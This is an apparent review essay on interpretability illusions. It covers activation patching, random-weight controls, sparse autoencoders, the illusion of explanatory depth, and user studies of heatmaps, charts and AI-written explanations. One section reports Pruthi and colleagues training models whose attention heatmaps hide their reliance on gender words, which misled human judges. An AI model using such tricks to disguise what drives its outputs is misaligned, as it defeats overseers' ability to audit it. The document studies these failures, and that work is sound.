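Makelov and colleagues used a tiny network that copies its input to show how this can mislead. From an input x, the network computes three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

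Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The internal numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the output for an input of 5, but only by using the difference in the first number to switch on the second, which the network never uses without the patch. The researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude from this result that the network stores its input along this direction.

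They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John is handing something to the other person. The model correctly continues with "Mary". To do this, the model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search to find a direction carrying this information in one feed-forward block, although earlier work had found that the block contributed little to the task. They then patched from sentences with the names in the opposite order and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. (They used the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

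| What they patched | Direction in the feed-forward block | Direction in the main vector after that layer |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on later steps | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole block or vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the main vector kept nearly all its effect in each test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a success for the method. The direction in the feed-forward block lost most of its effect, and replacing the block's entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers also found a more effective direction after giving the block random weights, so a successful patch there does not show that the block had learned anything about the names.

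In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the search method, which several of them had helped to develop. They objected that removing the ineffective part of a direction can also lead researchers to reject sound explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the input. Yet when they removed the ineffective part of that direction, patching from 5 into 1 raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original change.

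Wu and colleagues got that figure because they removed part of a direction, which leaves a shorter vector, and didn't restore its length to 1. With the length restored, the patch again gives 5. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues had also acknowledged that the distinction was artificial there, because a different choice of internal coordinates would swap the two directions' roles. So Wu and colleagues' broader point holds that an ineffective part doesn't prove an illusion, because inputs naturally cause variation that doesn't affect later steps.

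Wu and colleagues also criticised the experiments. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. They added that the percentage measure can make a small change look large, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as about 50%. This is a fair warning, but GPT-2's usual preference was about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall on this measure would reduce it to about 6 to 1. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that changed the model's answers about landmarks and other facts. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts, so it would probably not work on others.

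The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. In their own tests, Wu and colleagues also found that the feed-forward block held hardly any information about the names' positions. Wu and colleagues see the dormant pathway as an interesting fact about the network, while Makelov and colleagues see it as a trap. Both views can be right, but someone shown only the 46.7% figure would probably look for the information in the wrong place.

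In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common intervention methods all push a model's vectors outside their normal range. Simple geometry makes this likely. If normal vectors fill a circle of radius 1, combining the horizontal position of (1, 0) with the vertical position of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call the change harmless if later steps ignore it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the researchers haven't checked. Whether the change matters depends on the claim. Activating a hidden pathway is no problem for someone who wants to show that a patch can control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works.

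### Simplified copies that fail on new data

A model's internal vectors have far more dimensions than a page, so pictures of them must leave out most of the information. Researchers usually keep the few dimensions that vary most and assume that these contain what matters. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by building copies of models that ran on only the simplified vectors.

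Researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, the kind of task on which Wen and colleagues had found near-arbitrary attention patterns. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The researchers then made a simplified copy of the model by reducing the queries and keys in the second attention layer to four dimensions. When a string's arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the copy made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from it, so anyone who relied on the copy to understand the original would have underestimated it.

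Another simplification had the opposite fault and would have made the model look more reliable than it was. The researchers made the layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. The simplified copy matched the original well on most tests, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate.

The researchers also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified copies again matched the original models less well on the unfamiliar languages. This gap between languages was smaller where several nearby clues could help the prediction, and larger where the model had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets. A simplified picture that is accurate for familiar inputs can be less accurate for unfamiliar ones, and people often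 want an explanation to predict what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs.

### Patterns in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found "active" regions in its brain. The researchers had compared so many points that some seemed significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 comparisons of noise produce about 50 false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has a similar problem. It demonstrates this with a BERT model that had random weights and processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several measurements of the model's internals correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the model's vectors predicted the sentiment better than chance.

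A standard statistical correction removes the false correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because a random network still gives different words different vectors. Information about the review therefore remains available, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. Researchers need to compare a trained network with a random one as well as with chance.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside language models. Each one learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of the model's vectors from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will correspond to one concept. They often have a language model describe each feature, then test whether the description helps identify the tokens that activate it.

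Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell nearly to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

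Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to describe correctly, so it gets a high score without revealing anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores can't establish the meaning of features from trained models, not that those features are meaningless.

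Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder. The directions or activation patterns in these restricted versions stayed random or close to random throughout training. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Scores were also close for finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The restricted versions were not pure noise, because the rest of each autoencoder could still learn and in one version the directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. But if full training had found the model's true concepts, one would expect it to have a larger advantage.

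The researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features but missed nearly all the rare ones. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild a model's vectors fairly well from the wrong features.

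Experiments that intervene in a network can produce the same kind of false discovery. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers look for a mapping, usually linear, between its internal vectors and the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable and check whether the network's output changes as it would under the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. Using flexible mappings, they matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the task with Mary and John with 100% accuracy, even though those models cannot do the task. Simpler mappings were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the mapping carries some information, but the researchers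 know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

### Controls that could show a pattern to be empty

Researchers can check for all of these errors by applying the same method where the claimed pattern should be absent and reporting how much of it still appears. The right control depends on the claim. Researchers can use a network with random weights to test whether a pattern depends on training, and shuffle the labels to test whether it depends on the link between inputs and answers. To test whether one layer matters, they can randomise only that layer. To check a claim about what a neuron means, they need to test it on sentences from another dataset. For a claim about where a model stores information, they can patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction.

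Many of these controls take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can rotate a layer's vectors at random or shuffle labels without retraining the model. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic significance test, because the probability that the real result would be stronger than all twenty by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

Passing such a test does not make an explanation correct. A trained network may contain several routes that could each produce the same behaviour, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the usual experiments often cannot single out one explanation. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or at least stating which ones remain possible. A failed control also needs careful interpretation, because a faithful explanation may legitimately stay partly the same, as Binder and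 colleagues showed with saliency maps.

Someone who sees only the heatmap cannot tell whether its makers ran any of these controls. Showing it beside a heatmap from an untrained copy of the model would at least let a non-expert see how much of the pattern comes from the input image alone.

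## Why people overrate their understanding, and whether AI explanations make it worse

Interpretability researchers can check a persuasive explanation of a model against an untrained copy or a new dataset. People who see only the finished display have to rely on their own sense of whether they understand it, and psychologists have found that this sense is unreliable even for everyday objects such as zippers and can openers.

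### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They taught participants a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then asked them to rate how well they understood 48 items. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation for each of four items, in which each step had to lead to the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again after each stage.

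People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. After reading the expert's account, they rated their original understanding about one point lower than they had at first. They rated their new understanding higher, which suggests that they had not simply lost confidence in everything.

*Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller illusion for facts and for stories, such as film plots, than for devices, and none for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Psychologists therefore usually distinguish the illusion from general overconfidence. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

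A loss curve involves knowledge of both facts and mechanisms. A person either knows that the loss is 2.18 or doesn't. People are more likely to overrate their understanding of what the model has learned, because that is a question about a mechanism.

### Proposed causes

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four reasons Rozenblit and Keil suggested for why people overrate their understanding. The most relevant here is that people mistake knowing the names of a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together. Someone who can name a bicycle's pedals, chain and gears may feel they understand how it changes gear. Visible parts have a similar effect, because people concentrate on them and neglect the hidden ones.

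People also overestimate how much they will remember of what they have observed. They rarely practise explaining things, so they have few chances to find out that they can't. They also can't easily tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, whereas they know at once whether they can name the capital of France.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) discusses another confusion, between knowing how to use a device and knowing how it works. A person pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. If people rate their understanding with this easier question in mind, a high rating may accurately reflect that they know how to use the device, even if they don't know how it works.

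Later researchers have suggested more reasons why people overrate their understanding. People may feel that they ought to know about a subject, think about a device so abstractly that they don't notice the gaps in their knowledge, or mistake access to information for knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that asking an AI system could encourage this last mistake, especially if people take a shallow answer for a deep one.

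Several of these causes could apply to attention heatmaps. Non-experts know the word "attention" but not the calculation it refers to. The coloured words show only part of that calculation, and the heatmap leaves out the value vectors, the other heads and the later layers. While looking at the heatmap, people can see which words have the largest weights, and may mistake this for being able to predict what the model will do with another sentence. But this reasoning draws on research about household devices, which are very different from AI models, so it needs testing with displays of AI models.

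### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual interpretation of the drop in ratings is that people discover specific gaps in their knowledge. If so, trying to explain a zipper should make them doubt their understanding of zippers but not of snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by having people rate their understanding of six things, explain one, and then rate all six again.

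Their first two experiments used only mechanical devices. The third mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows average ratings before and after the task, on a seven-point scale.

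| Experiment | The thing people explained | The five things they did not explain | All six things, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (devices) | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | – |
| 2 (devices) | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3 (mixed) | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

After explaining one item, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood the others at least as much as their rating for the one they had explained. In the third experiment, people who explained how speedometers work or how snow forms rated their understanding of that item slightly higher afterwards and their understanding of the other five lower. It is hard to see how explaining one item could have revealed specific gaps in their knowledge of the other five.

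The control group's ratings also fell. In the second experiment, they fell by 0.19, about half as much as ratings of the explained device. In the third, they fell by 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the thing people had explained, so most of the classic effect could have come from answering the same question twice. People may lower their second answer because they have had more time to think, or because they assume the experimenter is asking again out of suspicion that they exaggerated. Fewer people completed the explanation task than the copying task, which could also have affected the comparison.

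Meyers and colleagues offer two alternatives to the original account. Failing to explain one thing may make people doubt what they know about others, or the illusion may be general overconfidence after all. Ratings for procedures did not drop, which counts against general overconfidence. But they cite an unpublished study in which explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. Most people can presumably explain that quite well, so a sense of failure may not fully account for the lower ratings.

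The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments with a quicker version of the procedure, in which people reflected on how well they could explain something but didn't explain it. Their ratings of their own understanding fell by as much after five seconds of reflection as after twenty. Meyers and colleagues think much of this drop, too, could come from having people rate themselves twice.

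This means that a drop in someone's self-rating is poor evidence of how much they had overrated their understanding of that particular subject, although people may still rate themselves inaccurately to begin with. In a study of AI displays, the comparison group should therefore also rate its understanding twice.

### Whether pictures are persuasive in themselves

Heatmaps and loss curves might also inflate confidence simply because they are pictures and look scientific. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* lists moving pictures among the possible reasons people overrate what they have learned from a video. Two well-known experiments seemed to show that still pictures could make weak claims more convincing, but neither result has replicated well.

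In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short, badly reasoned articles about invented brain research. One article's argument was that watching television improves math ability because watching television and doing math activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning as more sensible when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

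Robert Michael and colleagues tried to build on this finding but could not reproduce it. In 2013 they reported ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, they found that a brain image had little or no influence. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah reached a similar conclusion the same year from three experiments with 988 people.

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink made a similar claim about charts. In one of their experiments, people read that a new drug reduced illness, and some also saw a simple chart that repeated the figures in the text. About 97% of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who saw only the text. Only 61 people took part, so the difference is roughly nine people.

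Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated the study four times, with 623 people in all, and published the results in 2018. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. They also considered a more favourable explanation of the original result, that the chart helped people judge how well the drug worked. They found some evidence that it improved understanding, though only very slightly.

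Together, these replications are good evidence against the idea that any scientific-looking picture makes people believe a claim. They are weaker evidence about heatmaps of AI models, because they mostly measured whether people accepted a conclusion, not whether people felt they understood a mechanism. Schuff and colleagues' heatmaps and bar charts contained the same numbers, but people who saw the heatmaps felt the program was more predictable than people who saw the bar charts did. The format of a picture may therefore affect how well people think they understand a program, even if adding a picture does little to make them believe a claim.

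Irrelevant words may be more persuasive than irrelevant pictures. In 2008, Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Adding an irrelevant phrase about brain areas made the bad explanations more satisfying to everyone except experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same effect in 2015, and found that adding brain images did not strengthen it. A fluent written explanation that accompanies a heatmap or dashboard may likewise persuade non-experts even if it explains nothing.

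### A heatmap of loan decisions

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to an AI model. Participants acted as private lenders on a lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model, a random forest, combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower.

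The researchers coloured the table by SHAP score, which made it a heatmap. Red marked values that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, blue marked values that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger effects. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by seven percentage points. Participants could load new sets of requests and enter an invented borrower to see what the model would predict.

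Forty people, most of them without practical knowledge of AI, did the study on a video call with a moderator, and another 107 did it online without a moderator. Everyone explored the shaded table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and then saw their score and the correct answers. The online group first spent five minutes with an unshaded table that showed only the predictions.

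| When people rated their understanding (1 to 7) | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After the unshaded table | – | 4.33 |
| After the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant a person understood the relative importance of each fact about the borrower. A rating of 7 meant they also knew the exact effects and how the facts interacted. The online group rated themselves 4.75 on average, so they were claiming a fairly strong understanding.

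Their test results did not support it. On six questions, participants chose which of five bands a predicted risk would fall in, and on two they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The moderated group did only slightly better, at 2.85. The online group's answers were off by an average of 1.22 bands, compared with 1.7 expected by chance. Both groups had learned something, but neither could reliably predict the model's output.

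Six participants in the moderated group thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest what went wrong. They understood individual cases but had trouble judging how typical each case was. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk because they missed that other facts, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some assumed that if having two dependants changed the risk in one direction, having more must change it further, and called the model illogical when this was false.

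The results fit the illusion of explanatory depth less neatly than the paper's title implies. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, trying to explain was enough to lower people's ratings of their own understanding. The same happened in the paper's moderated group, where the average rating fell by 0.65. In the online group, neither the written explanation nor the test produced a significant drop, and ratings fell by a point only when people learned their scores.

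A poor score on any subject would probably lower almost anyone's rating of themselves. The size of the drop depended on the score, and online participants lowered their ratings even when they got five of the eight answers right. Some of them may have understood the model moderately well and been discouraged by a hard test. The study had no group that received a poor score on an unrelated subject, so its results can't show whether participants were just reacting to a poor score or had realised that they misunderstood the model.

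This rival explanation doesn't account for everything. People who had judged their understanding accurately should have expected to score about three out of eight, so they had little reason to change their rating. It also can't explain the moderated group's drop after writing, which came before the test. That drop was more than three times as large as those in Meyers and colleagues' copying groups, though having a moderator present may have made people more modest. The moderated group also spent longer exploring the shaded table (9.8 minutes on average, against 3.8), so they may have noticed more of what they didn't understand.

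The heatmap's contribution is also unclear. Self-ratings rose by 0.42 when the shading appeared, but by then people had also had more time and could try out invented borrowers. Nobody took the test before seeing the shading, so the rise may have reflected real learning. The online group had already rated themselves at 4.33 after five minutes with no explanation, which is higher than their final rating, so much of their overconfidence probably predated the heatmap.

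The study by Chromik and colleagues is good evidence that educated lay people overrate their understanding of a model while using a heatmap of its decisions, but weak evidence that the heatmap caused this. Data scientists have also taken charts of this kind at face value. The study tested one small model and one kind of display, so the results may not carry over to text, images or loss curves.

### Adding written explanations to charts

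*Can AI Help Explain AI?* found that adding AI-written explanations to visual displays of models raised people's perceived understanding by 0.35 and their trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. The 128 participants saw seven displays, including coloured words from a biography, a SHAP chart and a heatmap of a circuit board. They went through the set twice, once with explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and once without, in random order. Each time, they rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and with a similar statement about trusting its prediction.

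Results varied a lot across participants and displays. Perceived understanding rose for 55.5% of participants and fell for 25.8%. The median rise was 0.14, equivalent to one extra point on one of the seven displays. The largest average gain was for the circuit-board heatmap (0.53) and the smallest was for the coloured words (0.19). The coloured words already had the highest ratings, averaging 4.26 out of 5 across both versions, so people felt they needed little help with them. Jain and Wallace's "waste" heatmap looks much like the coloured words, and its apparent clarity is a large part of the problem.

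The evidence that explanations increase perceived understanding is stronger than the evidence that they increase trust. In a comparison limited to people's first time through the displays, before anyone had seen both versions, perceived understanding was still 0.35 higher with explanations. Trust was only 0.10 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This smaller comparison is less precise, so it doesn't rule out an effect on trust, but the evidence for one depends on people having seen both versions.

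The experiment did not measure objective understanding, which the paper leaves to future work. The paper acknowledges that its results could mean the text truly helped people or created an "illusion" of understanding. Participants with less experience of such displays gained more. This may be because they had more to learn, but the paper also mentions overconfidence as a possible reason. It recommends using comprehension checks and error-detection tasks when the stakes are high.

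The time people spent on each page suggests that many did not read the explanations in full. The explanation of the circuit-board heatmap is nearly 200 words long and would take a typical reader about 45 seconds, but the median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including the time to give the ratings. This display had the largest gain in perceived understanding. Over all seven displays, the text added only 1.4 seconds to the median time. Participants whose perceived understanding rose more tended to spend slightly less extra time (a correlation of −0.18).

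Most people therefore probably skimmed the text, and may have felt better informed because it was there. Skimming could still have taught them something about how to read the heatmap, such as that yellow marks the areas that most influenced the model's assessment. But that falls well short of understanding how the model works, which is what they rated. An earlier run with 63 people and text from GPT-4o is evidence against skimming. In that run, the explanations nearly doubled the median time, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, and perceived understanding rose slightly more, by 0.43.

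The paper also reports that perceived understanding statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust (0.24 of 0.26). But people rated both their own understanding and their trust on the same displays, so a generally favourable impression of the text could have raised both ratings. The result therefore doesn't show that better understanding made people trust the models.

The experiment had no objective measure of understanding, so it supports only the conclusion that adding AI-written text makes people feel they understand a model better. Researchers could test whether that feeling is justified by asking people to predict the model's output for new cases, with and without the text. Making these predictions may also help correct overconfidence. A third group could read uninformative text of the same length, since people found bad explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant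 neuroscience.

Testing the text with a misleading display would also help. GPT-5.6 Sol received an image of each chart and a description of the model's task, data and performance, but had no access to the model, so it could not have checked whether a heatmap was faithful. A clear account of an unfaithful heatmap might only make the heatmap more convincing.

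## How heatmaps and charts affect trust and the detection of errors

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately made false heatmaps to test whether people would notice. They trained models to give almost no attention to certain words while still using those words to make predictions, then asked people to judge the models from their heatmaps.

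### Heatmaps that hide what a model uses

For each task, Pruthi and colleagues chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ ln(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty is 0.69λ if the forbidden words receive half of the attention and 0.01λ if they receive 1%. Training therefore moves attention away from these words, but the model can still use them in other ways.

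In one task, a model classified the subject of a short biography as a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue, and then forbade words such as "she" and "Mr". The table shows results for a recurrent model with λ set to 0.1.

| Task (forbidden words) | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention on forbidden words | With the penalty: accuracy, attention on forbidden words |
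|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician (gender words) | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Gender of a biography's subject (gender words) | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.000001% |
| Film review followed by an unrelated sentence (the review) | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |
| Reference letters (the student's rank and percentile) | 74.7% | 77.5%, 4.9% | 76.9%, 3.9% |

In the first two tasks, attention to the gender words almost disappeared and accuracy did not fall. Models without access to those words were less accurate, so the penalised models must still have been using them. The method worked less well on the other two tasks. On film reviews the recurrent model lost much of its accuracy, and on reference letters a λ large enough to remove the attention also removed the benefit of the forbidden words. But the method did work on film reviews with BERT. Even the head that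 attended most to the review gave it almost no weight, and accuracy only fell from 90.8% to 90.7%.

The models avoided the penalty in ways that a heatmap does not show. In the recurrent model, information about gender spread to neighbouring words before the attention step. When the researchers set the attention on gender words to exactly zero, the model still identified the subject's gender in over 99% of biographies. A simpler model could not mix information between words before the attention step, but it gave the penalized words much longer vectors, which made up for their small attention weights.

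Three graduate students who did not know about the research then looked at 50 heatmaps from each of three surgeon-or-physician models and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes in 66% of cases for the ordinary model. They never answered yes for the penalised model or for an adversarial model of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained. All three models were about 96% accurate.

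The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave the ordinary model 3.00, the penalised model 2.67 and the adversarial model 1.00. The adversarial model usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, which looked wrong. The penalised model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", so its heatmaps were almost as convincing as the ordinary model's.

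This is the most direct evidence that a false heatmap can mislead people about what a model uses, but it comes from only three people. Their "no" answers may also have meant only that they had seen no sign of gender bias, not that they believed the model was free of it, because the full option was that the student had "no reason to suspect" an influence. The students chose this option every time for the adversarial model, even though they gave its heatmaps the lowest possible rating. The experiment shows that hiding attention removes a warning that people would otherwise act on. It does not show how confident the students were, and it had no group that judged the models without a heatmap.

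### Data scientists who took charts at face value

In the first experiment in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), the researchers planted faults in the data but did not alter the explanation tools. The 11 participants, who worked with machine learning at a large technology company, received a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six participants had charts from a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about a person, and five had SHAP charts.

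The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the chart of age against income. Only four participants remarked on it, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant who saw the spike wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense.

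On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. The 2.5 average may overstate how much they noticed on their own, because two of the questions nearly revealed the problem. When asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, ten participants doubted it. Participants noticed the other four data problems in 11 of 44 possible cases.

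A person can read a chart correctly and confidently without suspecting a fault in the data behind it. A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience tested more directly whether they understood the charts. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score axis represented on any of the three types of chart, and about half misunderstood it altogether.

The researchers swapped the chart labels for about half of the participants, so that the least important facts appeared most important. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real ones. But the two groups were about equally willing to put the model into use and about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. Roughly two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness for use above the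 midpoint of the scale.

The drop in confidence shows that people did not simply accept whatever picture they saw. Those who felt more confident that they understood the charts also did better on four factual questions about them (a correlation of 0.49), and people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. The survey had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts made anyone more willing to use a faulty model. It does show that some training in machine learning is not enough to make people read these charts properly, so most non-experts are unlikely to read them properly either.

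### Faith in unexplained numbers

Training dashboards also display many numbers that newcomers cannot interpret. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) studied how people react to such numbers when they accompany a robot's actions. In the study, 96 students taking an AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming watched videos of three simulated robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava.

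The robots moved identically, but each presented different information as it moved. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed a list of unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring, but the researchers did not tell participants that. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities and explained their rankings.

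Both groups generally preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed they could use the numbers to find faults, even when they did not know what the numbers meant. The online workers preferred the robot that announced its moves to the one with numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them.

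Training in AI therefore did not protect people from this mistake, and may have made it more likely. Across all five qualities, the students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher. However, the groups also differed in other ways, since one was made up of university students and the other of paid online workers. The rankings also measure only which robot people preferred, not how much they trusted any of them. A loss value at least has a label, but a newcomer who doesn't know what "cross-entropy" means may react to it similarly.

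### Predicting what an image classifier will do

If a heatmap improves people's understanding of a model, it should help them predict the model's output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning. Each participant predicted whether an image classifier would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. To help with each prediction, the researchers showed them 12 similar photographs with the classifier's answers.

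Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 similar photographs. They predicted the classifier's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps. The difference is less than one extra correct prediction out of 14, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Showing the classifier's numerical scores made no significant difference.

Across both groups, participants predicted the classifier's answers well when it was right (79.4%) but did worse than chance when it reported an animal that was not there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). They expected the classifier to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%. The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, better than either group, though participants had no way of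 knowing this. The researchers deliberately included many errors and avoided photographs on which the classifier was very confident, so the task was harder than predicting its everyday behaviour.

The maps changed what people noticed. When participants listed what they thought the classifier responded to, 83.9% of the items from those who saw maps were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% from those who did not. Participants who saw maps also mentioned backgrounds and colours less often. This focus may have hurt as well as helped them, because a saliency map cannot mark a general property of a picture, such as brightness or contrast, even if the classifier is sensitive to it.

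People who saw the maps scored slightly higher on tests of understanding but were no more confident than the other groups, which is the opposite of false understanding. Better maps might have helped more. The study used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. In the same year, Leon Sixt and colleagues found that maps from this and several similar methods did not depend on what the network's later layers had learned.

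### Recognising a wrong prediction

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use visual explanations to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Its 19 studies each had 50 online participants, who on average knew little about machine learning. The explanations included Grad-CAM heatmaps and stored image patches that a model compared with the new picture. Many of the pictures showed birds, because most people cannot name bird species and would have to rely on the explanation. Participants also did not see the names of the predicted classes.

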